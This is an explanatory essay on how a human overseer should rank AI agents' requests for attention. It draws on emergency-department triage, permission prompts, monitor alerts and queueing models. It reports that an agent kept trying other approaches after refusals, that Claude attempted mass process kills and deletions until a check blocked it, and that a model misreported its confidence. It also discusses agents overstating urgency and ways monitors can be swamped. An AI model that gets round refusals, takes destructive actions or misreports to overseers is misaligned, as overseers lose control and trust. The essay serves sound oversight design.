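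They tested the four groups in a computer simulation of a department with 22 beds and four doctors, using a year of arrivals at Michigan. The simulated nurses misjudged urgency 10% of the time and complexity 17% of the time. Compared with ranking by urgency alone, the new order reduced adverse events (setbacks in a patient's health) by 9.4% and shortened the average stay by 7.6%, or 36 minutes. Most of the gain came from the order in which patients were called from the waiting room. When the simulated doctors chose at random among the patients already in rooms, adverse events still fell by 7.9% and the average stay by 7.0%. The benefit was larger in busier departments.

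The approach still helped when nurses misjudged complexity a quarter of the time. Mistaking a complex patient for a simple one did slightly more harm than the reverse, because that patient moves up the queue and delays many others, while a simple patient mistaken for complex delays only themselves. Nurses in São Paulo overestimated the work far more often than they underestimated it, which is the less harmful error, but they were predicting types of resource, not encounters with a doctor.

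The simulation is not a fully independent test of the c-mu rule, because each kind of patient suffered adverse events at a constant average rate, the pattern of harm for which the rule is best. The researchers also counted every event equally and left out deaths because they were so rare. A 9.4% drop in adverse events could therefore conceal a serious delay for a few patients with true deadlines. The simulation included no patients with a torn aorta, who would have such a deadline.

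### Separate streams for quick cases

A department can also use effort to decide which queue a patient joins. It can give quick cases their own rooms and staff, as many American hospitals do with levels 4 and 5, and rank patients by urgency within each stream. Quick cases then do not wait behind long treatments, and urgent arrivals cannot keep taking the doctor away from the lowest levels. This prevents much of the prolonged waiting that strict priority causes for low-urgency patients in a single queue.

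A drawback of separate streams is that a doctor in one may have nothing to do while patients wait in the other. Saghafian and colleagues reduced this problem by letting a doctor or bed serve the other stream when its own had no one waiting. In their simulation, dividing patients by complexity and ranking them by urgency led to 5.7% fewer adverse events and 4.8% shorter stays than dividing them by urgency and ranking them by complexity. Once each stream has enough staff for its workload, differences in treatment time matter less, and staff can serve the patients within it in order of danger.

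Streaming by complexity also beat a single queue ranked by urgency alone, but did worse than a single queue ranked by both. It beat the combined ranking only when the researchers assumed that doctors in the simple stream would work 10% faster because routine cases are easier to standardise. They consider 10% conservative, based on other industries. A department that cannot achieve that speed-up would do better to keep one queue and use complexity to break near-ties in urgency.

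Results from a real department are more modest. In a 13-week field trial at Mayo Clinic Arizona, a rule for deciding where patients should receive care shortened the average stay by 11 minutes (Shryock, 2026). The rule identifies patients whom staff can safely treat without a bed, so the trial tested a different use of triage information from the Michigan simulation. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Study*, the trial covered 11,015 patients, the reduction was 4.2%, and return visits within 72 hours did not increase. Return visits are a limited check on safety because they don't count patients who got worse while waiting.

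## How are AI agents' requests for human attention ranked today?

A person overseeing several AI agents faces a queue much like a triage nurse's. No agent product seems to have a published rule for ordering the requests, though products do have rules about when an agent must ask. IT support and content moderation have rules about what staff should look at first, and researchers have begun to model the agents' queue. Many agents stop until someone answers, whereas a patient's illness continues during the wait, so the kind of request matters a great deal for ranking.

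### Four kinds of escalation

| Escalation | What the agent does meanwhile | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request for permission | Pauses before the action | The action does not happen, and the work behind it stalls |
| Clarifying question | Pauses, does other parts of the task, or looks for the answer itself | The task finishes late, or the agent guesses |
| Report of an error under way | May stop, but the damage can continue | Harm grows until someone repairs the fault |
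| Alert from a monitor | Keeps running | Nothing, if the alert is false; otherwise the harm goes ahead |

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has by default asked for permission before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If nobody answers, the work is usually just delayed, unless the agent has paused halfway through something that cannot be left half done, such as moving a database. An agent may not stop after a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, after which the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

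*Clarifying questions.* *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents working for one person in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The first is preparing a daily sales report and needs to know whose midnight marks the start of each day. The second is building a checkout and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused. An agent could instead continue work that does not depend on the answer, search old records for the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds one.

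In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check blocked the commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the deletions had begun, pausing the agent might not have stopped them, and more work would have been lost every minute.

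Some requests for attention are alerts from a monitor, a program or second AI model that watches an agent and flags suspicious behaviour. Because the agent keeps running, leaving an alert unread has the same effect as deciding to let the agent continue. The agent resembles the stable crash patient, who may have a hidden injury, except that the person who should be watching the agent may not have looked yet.

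A user's settings can change which kind of request the user receives. If a user lets an agent approve its own actions, the user may first learn of a mistake when it is already under way, instead of from a permission request that would have waited for an answer.

### How often agents ask, and how carefully people answer

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, where a turn is the work between the agent starting and stopping. Claude classified why it had stopped. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to request test results or diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to ask for approval in 11%. These figures cover stops that Claude chose to make, so they probably leave out most automatic permission prompts. Claude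 asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The automatic prompts are far more numerous. Anthropic says they require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Plans also come up less often and give a person more to disagree with.

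Anthropic tested more directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent on a coding task. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

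The testers were working in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so developers may do better on their own code. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its own product. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall within a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start. The fall also fits earlier research on permission prompts, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings.

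Many users avoid permission prompts. By Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that the user's review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Reading the script might take ten minutes, while clicking "approve" takes a second, so a request can get much less effort than it needs.

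Anthropic found that users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they are new and in over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch and step in instead of approving actions in advance, although they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Someone who works this way will receive fewer permission requests, and more of the requests they do receive will concern an agent that is still running.

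### How many agents one person supervises

Most people outside AI companies supervise one agent at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted the most Codex agents each user ran at once during a week in June 2026.

| Users | Never ran agents in parallel | Peaked at five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | 63.9% | – |
| Organisations' accounts | 67.4% | – |
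| OpenAI staff | 10.7% | 28.6% |

Most of the outside users who ran agents in parallel never had more than two at once. Across all users, more than 10% ran three or more agents at some point each week. The figures are weekly peaks, so even OpenAI staff may usually supervise fewer agents than the table shows.

By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts the ratio at 19 to one in the company's research teams. Agents can run overnight, so a ratio of six does not mean that each employee watches six at a time. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

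Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting does not harm an idle agent, so how much a delay matters depends on what the task is holding up.

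Willison (2026) quotes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company, some of whom ran several agents in parallel and found themselves continually switching attention and checking outputs. Wang and colleagues report that employees at Anthropic have built their own tools to triage competing requests. The criteria in those tools would be the closest thing in daily use to a triage scale for agents' requests, but Anthropic does not seem to have published them.

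### Which criteria the existing rules use

| Rule | What it decides | Potential harm | Time until harm | Overseer's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings in agent products | Whether an agent must ask | Yes | No | No |
| Impact-and-urgency matrix in IT support | Which fault comes first | Yes, as impact | Yes, as urgency | No |
| Meta's queue for content review | Which post comes first | Yes, as severity and likelihood | Partly, as spread | No |
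| Deferral to experts with limited capacity | Which cases an expert sees | Yes, as errors avoided | Usually not | Yes, in some versions |
| Model by Wang and colleagues | Which agent's question comes first | Combined with time in one weight | Combined with harm in one weight | The same for every question |

#### Permission settings

Coding agents sort actions by type into those they may take freely, those they must ask about first, and a few they may never take. Users can move an action between these tiers. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that Copilot CLI and Codex, for instance, let users approve an action once or grant wider permission for a session or longer. Anthropic's auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans since August 2026. It replaces most permission prompts with an automated check that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive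 or aimed outside the user's own systems. The check should never approve some categories of action, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination.

These methods rank requests by potential harm, mainly by whether the action can be undone. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible. That estimate relies on Claude's judgments of individual actions, often made without seeing the wider system.

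*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a research system for healthcare that also relies on severity. AI agents check one another's reasoning and call in a clinician under certain conditions. The system rated most of the cases that agents passed on as high or critical risk, and the agents were often highly confident in the cases they passed on. Whether they passed on a case depended more on the harm a wrong answer could do than on their doubt about the answer.

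These systems use severity to decide whether a request goes to the user. If six agents each ask permission for something irreversible, the user sees all six requests with no indication of which to read first. Anthropic has a finer scale of harm, from 0 (fully reversible) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company), with 7 for damage such as deleted rows in a live database. It used the scale to grade past sessions, not to rank waiting requests.

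In auto mode, Claude Code also goes back to asking the user if the check blocks Claude three times in a row or 20 times in a session. This count shows that the agent is stuck, not how much harm it could do, so an agent stuck on something trivial reaches the user in the same way as one that keeps attempting something dangerous.

Some companies let the overseers' workload affect which cases reach them. Wang and colleagues report that when staffing is tight, OpenTable, a restaurant booking service, can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents hand cases over to staff. Australian triage nurses, by contrast, learn to ignore how busy the department is when they choose a triage level. The two practices can be consistent if the company changes only how many cases reach a person and not how each case is rated.

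#### Impact and urgency in IT support

IT support teams commonly rank faults with a matrix of two ratings. Impact is how much of the organisation a fault affects, and urgency is how soon the organisation needs it fixed. In a common version each rating runs from 1 (high) to 3 (low), and

$$\text{priority} = \text{impact} + \text{urgency} - 1,$$

so that priority 1 is the most pressing and 5 the least. A shop whose payment system fails on a busy Saturday has a priority 1 fault. A fault that will stop everyone's pay at the end of the month has high impact and low urgency, which makes it priority 3. So does one employee's broken laptop ten minutes before a presentation, with low impact and high urgency.

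Teams usually attach a target time to each priority, as the Australasian scale does to its categories. The amount of work a fault needs affects which team gets it but not its priority. When an agent breaks a live system, the repair presumably enters this process like any other fault, so ongoing errors may be the one kind of escalation that already has an established ranking.

#### Severity, spread and likelihood in content moderation

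Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has said that it decides which posts its reviewers see first based on how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. A post that stays up while it waits for review can cause harm in the meantime, as can an agent that keeps running after an alert.

The three factors can be read as parts of the expected harm from delay. If a post has probability $p$ of breaking the rules, does harm $H$ per view if it does, and gains $v$ views a minute, each minute of waiting adds an expected harm of $pHv$. The rate of spread reflects urgency, because a post that nobody is sharing can wait. The rule does not include the reviewer's effort, although a long video in a language few reviewers speak takes much longer to judge than a photograph.

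### Experts with limited time

Research on deferral asks which cases a piece of software should decide and which it should pass to a human expert. Let $m_i$ be the expected harm if the software decides case $i$, and $e_i$ the expected harm if the expert does. Passing the case on saves

$$g_i = m_i - e_i.$$

An expert who can take only ten cases should get the ten where they would improve most on the software's results. If the expert would do no better than the software, handing over the case gains nothing, even if much could go wrong, just as seeing the patient with terminal cancer early would change little.

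If the limit is the expert's time and case $i$ takes $s_i$ minutes, it is better to rank cases by $g_i/s_i$, the harm avoided per minute. Suppose the expert has 30 minutes, and one case would take all of it and avoid 6 units of harm, while two others would take 15 minutes each and avoid 4 units each. The expert should see the two shorter cases, which together avoid 8 units, even though the long case avoids more harm than either one alone. The ratio resembles the c-mu rule, but its numerator is the harm that a better decision avoids, not the harm that waiting adds. This kind of deferral selects which cases an expert sees but usually doesn't specify when the expert sees them.

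The expert's reliability may also fall as cases pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that choose which of a coding agent's actions need approval. One escalates five actions a day and the other 500. The second guard's routine requests use up attention needed for the dangerous action, even though that guard looks more cautious. If Anthropic's testers were typical, a dangerous command had about a one in six chance of being refused among the first few prompts, and about one in twenty after 50 prompts. Each extra request therefore raises $e_i$ for later requests. The results in *Oversight Has a Capacity* come from modelling, not from studies of people.

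#### Ordering agents' questions against each other

Wang and colleagues come closest to a triage rule for agents. In their model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Each task has a delay weight, the penalty for each period it remains unfinished. If only the person can supply the answers and the agents have nothing else to do, it is best to answer questions in order from the highest weight to the lowest, which is the c-mu rule with equal answering times. If two such tasks have weights 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the question answered second waits an extra two periods on average. This adds an average penalty of 2 if the weight 1 task goes second and 8 if the weight 4 task does.

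When agents can search for answers themselves, the best order for two requests can depend on which others are waiting. In one example, task A has a weight of 4 and a 75% chance that its agent will find the answer in old records. Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If task C is also waiting, with a weight of 0.5 and no chance that its agent will find the answer, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because A will probably drop out of the queue and leave the person free for C. Wang and colleagues prove from this that no score based on each task alone, such as a triage level, can always give the best order. In the three-task example, however, answering A first is only about 4% worse than answering B first.

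Getting the order roughly right mattered much more in their simulations, which covered 864 groups of three or four tasks. When agents always asked, the average cost was 59% above the lowest possible if the person answered in random order and 31% above it if the person answered the highest weight first. Much of the remaining excess came from agents asking questions they could have answered themselves. A policy that also accounted for how the tasks in each pair would delay each other came within 0.1% of the lowest cost.

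A small trial tested that policy with real language-model agents and a scripted human. When the human was rarely available and searching was costly, the policy cost 11% less on average than one that ignored competition between tasks, though the saving varied widely across the ten groups of tasks in that setting. When the human was always available, the two policies cost nearly the same.

The model also gives a reason not to judge an agent by how rarely it asks. An agent with other work to do can lose less by asking early, because the answer may arrive while it is working. In one worked case, adding one unit of such work raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50% to 75%, but asking early still led to a smaller loss.

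Every answer in the model takes one period and the same effort from the person, so effort cannot affect the ranking. A question about a time zone and a request to check a script would count as equal work. Wang and colleagues note that people often answer several questions in one sitting, which would give agents a reason to have their questions ready at the same time.

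## Should potential harm, time until harm or overseer effort rank an agent's request?

Time until harm is the best guide to which request an overseer should take next, because the order of a queue affects only the harm caused by waiting. Ranking by time alone fails when small harms have early deadlines, so the size of the harm has to determine which deadlines are worth meeting. Overseer effort is most useful for ordering requests that can safely wait. An invented queue shows the problems with using each criterion alone.

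### Four requests and one overseer

Suppose that four agents' requests are waiting for the same person. Losses are in arbitrary units, which could be thousands of pounds.

| Request | Harm at stake | When the harm happens | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: permission to delete a database (agent paused) | 1,000 if the overseer wrongly approves | Only after approval; idling costs 0.5 a minute | 30 min |
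| E2: alert about a faulty payment run | 50 | When the run executes, in 20 minutes | 5 min |
| E3: report that an intruder is using a leaked password | 10 a minute, up to 300 | Already under way | 15 min |
| E4: question about the format of a report | 1 | If unanswered in 2 hours | 1 min |

The overseer finishes each review before starting the next and always reaches the right decision. Each request adds to the loss until its review ends. The 1,000 units are not in the totals because they depend on a wrong approval.

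| Criterion | Order | Deletion | Payment run | Password | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential harm, largest first | E1, E3, E2, E4 | 15 | 50 | 300 | 365 |
| Time until harm, soonest first | E3, E2, E4, E1 | 25.5 | 0 | 150 | 175.5 |
| Effort, shortest review first | E4, E2, E3, E1 | 25.5 | 0 | 210 | 235.5 |

The formatting question adds no loss in any of these orders. The best possible order handles the password first, then the payment run, the deletion and the formatting question, and loses 175 units. Ranking by time until harm loses within half a unit of that. Ranking by effort loses about a third more than the best order, and ranking by potential harm loses more than twice as much as the best order.

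### Potential harm

An overseer who handles only one request well should handle the one that could do the most damage. Potential harm is also the easiest of the three quantities to see, because much of it shows in the requested action. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice changes in risk by varying six features of a scenario: the intensity of the harm, its scale, the vulnerability of the target, how far other systems depend on it, the degree of oversight, and whether anyone can reverse the action. An overseer can often check these without forecasting anything. If the database has a recent backup, for example, the potential harm falls from 1,000 units to the work of restoring it.

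Fatigue is another reason to start with the gravest request, but it probably doesn't justify doing so in this queue. The paid testers who worked with Claude Code refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so an overseer may judge the deletion better while fresh. Taking the deletion first loses 190 units more than the best order, though. It would be the better choice only if freshness cut the chance of approving a harmful deletion by more than 19 percentage points. The testers' refusal rate fell by 12 points, and that was over 50 or more prompts, while the overseer here would review only two or three before the deletion. An overseer who felt tired after the urgent reviews could rest for ten minutes before the deletion, which would lose 5 units.

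The main problem with ranking requests by potential harm is that it counts damage that waiting does not cause. While the agent is paused, the database is as safe after an hour as after a minute. Severity and urgency tend to go together in hospitals because gravely ill patients usually get worse while they wait, but a paused agent's request can involve severe potential harm without being urgent.

Potential harm is a better guide to how carefully the overseer should read. A 30-minute review of the deletion adds 12.5 more units of idling loss than a 5-minute one. If nothing else is waiting, the longer review is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of approving a harmful deletion by more than 1.25 percentage points.

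### Time until harm

Ranking requests by time until harm correctly puts the paused agent last. The overseer also does not have to compare the value of a payment, a password and a report, which may be hard to express in the same units.

Ranking requests by time until harm does require deciding what counts as harm. Idling causes a loss from the first minute. If that loss counts as harm that has already begun, the deletion ties with the leaked password, and time alone gives no reason to put the password first. An overseer who then chose the deletion first would lose 365.

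A more general problem is that ranking by time treats all deadlines alike, however much is at stake. Suppose a fifth request, E5, comes from an agent that has found an offer worth 1 unit. The offer lapses in 10 minutes and takes 10 minutes to review. Ranking by time puts E5 after the password and ahead of the payment run, so the faulty payments go out while the overseer is reviewing an offer that has already lapsed. The total loss is 231.5, against 176 for the best order, which gives up the offer.

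A sensible overseer who ranked by time would skip a lapsed offer and lose only 176.5. But the same problem arises with an offer that the overseer can still save. If it lapsed after 18 minutes and took 3 minutes to review, the overseer would secure it, finish reviewing the payment run three minutes too late, and lose 227 in total. That order loses 50 units to save 1. The overseer therefore has to use the size of the harm to decide which deadlines to protect.

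### Effort

Because agents compete for the overseer's time, there is a good case for spending it where it lets the most work resume. With the original four requests, agents wait about 20 minutes on average for an answer if the overseer takes the shortest review first, compared with 27 minutes if the overseer ranks by time until harm and 44 by potential harm. If every agent has paused and each minute of idling is equally bad, shortest first is the best order, by the c-mu rule. Queues made up mostly of routine permission requests may come close to meeting these conditions.

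Ranking requests by overseer effort fails because it does not account for danger. In the example, the overseer spends six minutes on the formatting question and the payment run while the intruder does another 60 units of damage.

Ranking by effort also favors requests that look quick, so the ranking has to use the time a proper review needs. Otherwise an agent that split a 30-minute review into thirty one-minute prompts would move each of them to the front of the queue, and the overseer might never consider the change as a whole.

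A request that takes a long time to understand may also involve an unnoticed danger, just as a patient who needs many tests may have an undiagnosed illness. Handling the shortest requests first is therefore safe only once someone has good reason to think that the others can wait without harm.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The ranking depends most on the pause. Suppose that the deletion will go ahead after 30 minutes unless someone objects, and that it has a probability $p$ of being harmful. Reviewing it first still loses 365. Leaving it until after the password and the payment run loses

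$$165 + 1000\,p,$$

so the deletion should come first if $p$ is above 0.2. The overseer could avoid this choice by refusing the request unread, which takes seconds and leaves the database intact. A system in which silence means "no" does this automatically.

The ranking also depends on the loss from idling, because the deletion would deserve to go first only if that loss were more than 10 units a minute, 20 times the assumed rate. The loss might be that high for an agent that had paused halfway through moving a live database, with customers unable to use the service.

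The example also treats each review as a single block. If the overseer can revoke the password in the first minute and investigate later, the total loss falls from 175 units to 28, of which 10 are damage by the intruder and 18 are idling while the deletion waits. A second overseer would reduce the loss only to 165, because somebody would still spend 15 minutes on the password while the damage continued. In this queue, separating containment from investigation reduces the loss far more than a better ranking or more staff would.

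Harm need not grow at a steady rate, either. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models AI-generated incidents that can trigger further incidents. If the intruder can use the password to reach other systems, each minute of delay may do more harm than the one before, which strengthens the case for dealing with the password first. Delay can also lower the password's priority. If the intruder had been active for 25 minutes before the overseer looked, only 50 units of harm would be left to prevent, and all of it would occur within 5 minutes. A 15-minute review could not prevent any of it, so the password would drop to the back of the queue.

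Finally, the overseer in the example knows every number, although in practice someone has to estimate them.

### Who estimates the three quantities

In a hospital, one nurse usually rates everyone who arrives and gains nothing from any particular patient going first. An overseer could rate agents' requests in the same way, but spending two minutes on each of the five requests before acting on any would let the intruder do another 100 units of damage and the faulty payments go out. The agent that sends the request or a separate program could do the rating instead.

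A separate program can judge potential harm from the action itself. Anthropic uses one in Claude Code to block destructive or irreversible commands. According to Backslash Security, a security vendor, the program first applies a quick yes-or-no filter, then reasons more slowly about anything the filter flags. It receives only the user's messages and the proposed action, so that the agent's arguments cannot get a dangerous action approved. This would also limit its use for ranking, because without access to files or the results of earlier commands it may miss, for example, that a database has a backup.

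Agents are poor at judging how long their own work will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested models from four families on 68 tasks and found that they overestimated the duration by a factor of four to seven. In multi-step work, their estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. The models also struggled to say which of two tasks would take longer. On pairs chosen so that the harder-sounding task was the quicker one, GPT-5 was right 18% of the time. Timestamps alone do not solve this, according to *AgentTime* (2026).

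These results matter less when the deadline comes from outside the agent. For example, the overseer's software can read the time of the faulty run from the payment system's schedule instead of asking the agent. The results matter more when the deadline depends on how fast the agent works, such as the time at which it will run out of other tasks.

An estimate of harm often includes the chance that something has gone wrong, and agents misjudge that too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had finished its tasks predicted a success rate of 77% when the real rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs tended to give the most accurate estimates, though the agents were still overconfident. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. Whether they overestimated or underestimated their accuracy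 varied with the model and the subject. An overseer of several different agents therefore can't correct all their estimates with the same discount.

Effort is hard to estimate because it depends on someone else, which is also why nurses find it hard to predict tests. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tried to predict how much work it would take to review proposed code changes, using only what was known when they were submitted. Features of the submission explained only a modest part of the variation in the number of comments and the time to acceptance, probably because much depends on the reviewers and the project. The study recommends using such predictions only as advice.

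Rough estimates may be good enough on average. Wang and colleagues gave their policy for ordering agents' questions wrong values for the chance that a search would succeed and for how often the person was available. Its average cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74% above the lowest possible, although in the worst single case it was about 10% above. But these errors didn't involve the delay weights, which represent how much each task loses by waiting and are the values an agent would have reason to exaggerate.

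### When an agent overstates its own urgency

Some patients exaggerate to be seen sooner. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* describes people who had learned to complain of chest pain, collapse or shortness of breath, which moved them from green to yellow or orange. Doctors noticed the exaggeration during the consultation but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue, so the patient apparently faced no penalty.

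Honest patients can also overrate the urgency of their own cases. *A Comparison Between Computer-Assisted Self-Triage by Patients and Triage Performed by Nurses* found that a large share of patients put themselves in category 1. It suggests that patients understand that a symptom could be dangerous but are less able than staff to judge how likely that is. An agent that knows its own task well but knows little about the rest of the company could make the same mistake without intending to mislead.

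Scales that use a patient's own report to set the level can overestimate urgency. *Over-triage occurs when considering the patient's pain* found that the Korean scale overestimated the acuity of patients whose pain counted towards their level. Pain is a legitimate part of urgency, but an agent's report that its task is urgent isn't, unless a person or a deadline backs it up.

Nobody seems to have tested whether agents exaggerate urgency to get quicker answers. The closest evidence is about how agents report confidence. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an agent that reports high or low confidence before a user decides whether to give it a task, and that earns a fee each time the user does. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of their two-round game, because if the user believed every report, the agent could claim high confidence on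 a hard task and the user would blame a failure on bad luck.

A language model then took the agent's place and was told its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In a further test, it answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its own chance of being right. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by about twice that in the game. The game also halved the difference between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones.

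An agent whose training or user rewards fast completion has a comparable reason to call its request urgent. If the agent waiting to delete the database claimed that each minute of waiting lost 30 units, and the overseer believed it, the deletion would go first and add 190 units to the true loss.

Discounting such claims helps only partly. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could have gained from an honest agent. Most of that loss (71%) would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model misreported, because the reports no longer separated good bets from bad ones. Similarly, if every agent marks its request as urgent, discounting all the claims equally leaves the order unchanged.

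Overseers have one advantage over the user in that game, who learns how a task turned out only after handing it over. An overseer who opens an "urgent" request usually finds out whether it was urgent and, if it wasn't, can give less weight to that agent's later claims. Understated harm is harder to catch. A dangerous request that an agent describes as minor may sit at the back of the queue or never reach a person, so someone has to check a random sample of requests that seem unimportant. Asking the agent to explain itself is a weak substitute for these checks. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents' statements about who was responsible for a joint decision had little connection with how far they had compromised.

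### Rare catastrophes

Triage nurses accept many false alarms to avoid missing a few disasters. *The Effect of Pain on the Relationship Between Triage Acuity and Emergency Department Hospitalization Rate and Length of Stay* found fewer admissions than expected among level 1 patients with mild pain, many of whom had chest pain or wounds to the head or hands. The paper explains that nurses probably erred on the side of caution with chest pain, and doctors discharged some of these patients after tests.

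The same policy can produce more alerts than an overseer can review. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, and a monitor catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the rest. The overseer gets about 110 alerts, of which one in 11 is real. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes more than nine hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless. In the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, safety was highest when only some of the actions went to the reviewer.

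Ranking by expected harm does not solve the problem. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a million units has an expected harm of 100, twice that of the faulty payment run. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 10 and the payment run matters more. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so the ranking of the worst dangers would depend on the least certain estimates. Expected harm also treats one loss of a million as equal to a million losses of one, although a company might survive only the small losses.

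Software can often stop an agent as soon as a monitor raises an alert, while a nurse can't pause a possible heart attack to investigate it. At the idling rate assumed for the deletion, an hour's pause loses 30 units, less than the expected harm of 100. Pausing uses agents' time, which is usually easier to spare than the overseer's. This works only if stopping is safe and the agent does stop. One practitioner found that an agent may try another approach after a refusal.

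### Ratings that follow the workload

The Emergency Nurses Association reworded the American index out of concern that crowding could change triage ratings, although *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* found no sign of this in Korean records. Crowding may still affect later decisions. *The effect of overcrowding in emergency departments on the admission rate* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which it influenced whether doctors admitted patients.

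Ratings also come under pressure when people use them for other purposes. *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage Process* notes that Canadian triage levels are also used to estimate how ill patients are and how much work they create for doctors and nurses. If a company used the urgency of agents' requests to decide how many overseers to employ, the managers who set the ratings would have a reason to raise or lower them.

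Software does not get tired or feel sorry for a colleague with a full queue, so its ratings should depend less than a nurse's on how busy the day is. If someone changes a threshold to reduce the number of requests, the change can leave a record, whereas a nurse's quiet decision to choose level 3 does not. But workload can still affect the ratings through training, because a program that learned from which requests overseers answered first might treat requests as unimportant when overseers had just been too busy to read them.

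### Two stages or a single score

Under the Emergency Severity Index, staff first check for danger and count resources only for patients who seem stable. A similar rule for agents' requests would give priority to those where waiting is likely to cause serious harm before the overseer would otherwise reach them. The overseer would handle these in order of their deadlines, then take the others from the shortest review to the longest. If "serious" means at least 10 units, the order for the five-request queue is password, payment run, formatting question, offer, deletion, and the total loss is 181.5.

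A single score would combine everything at once. One natural choice is the harm that each minute of waiting adds, spread evenly up to any deadline, divided by the minutes of review:

| Request | Harm per minute of waiting | Review | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 10 | 15 min | 0.67 |
| Payment run | 2.5 (50 over 20 minutes) | 5 min | 0.50 |
| Deletion | 0.5 | 30 min | 0.017 |
| Offer | 0.1 (1 over 10 minutes) | 10 min | 0.010 |
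| Formatting question | 0.008 (1 over 2 hours) | 1 min | 0.008 |

This gives the best order, with a loss of 176. With accurate inputs, the score produces a loss 5.5 units lower than the two-stage rule does because it includes the loss from leaving the deletion until last.

The result reverses if the agent exaggerates the loss from idling. A claimed loss of 30 units a minute gives the deletion a score of 1.0, which puts it first and raises the true loss to 366. Under the two-stage rule, the deletion stays among the requests that can wait, as long as the first question is answered by checking whether the agent has paused and not by relying on the agent's estimate of the loss. A yes-or-no fact that software can check is harder to inflate than a number that the agent supplies.

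Errors in the estimates also multiply in the score. If the estimate of harm is twice the true figure and the estimates of time and effort are half the true figures, the score is eight times too high. An error of that size would not lift the offer above the payment run, whose score is 50 times as high, but it could easily reverse the order of the password and the payment run, with a loss of 50 units. In practice, a score made from rough estimates can sort requests into broad groups but can't reliably rank them within a group, so it does little more than a set of levels would.

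*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* raises a different objection, that a bare risk score forces reviewers either to repeat the work that produced it or to take it on trust. An overseer can tell what to do from "Payments execute at 10:20" but not from "0.50". The source proposes that each flag show, among other things, what the system has paused, but it does not measure whether this saves reviewers time.

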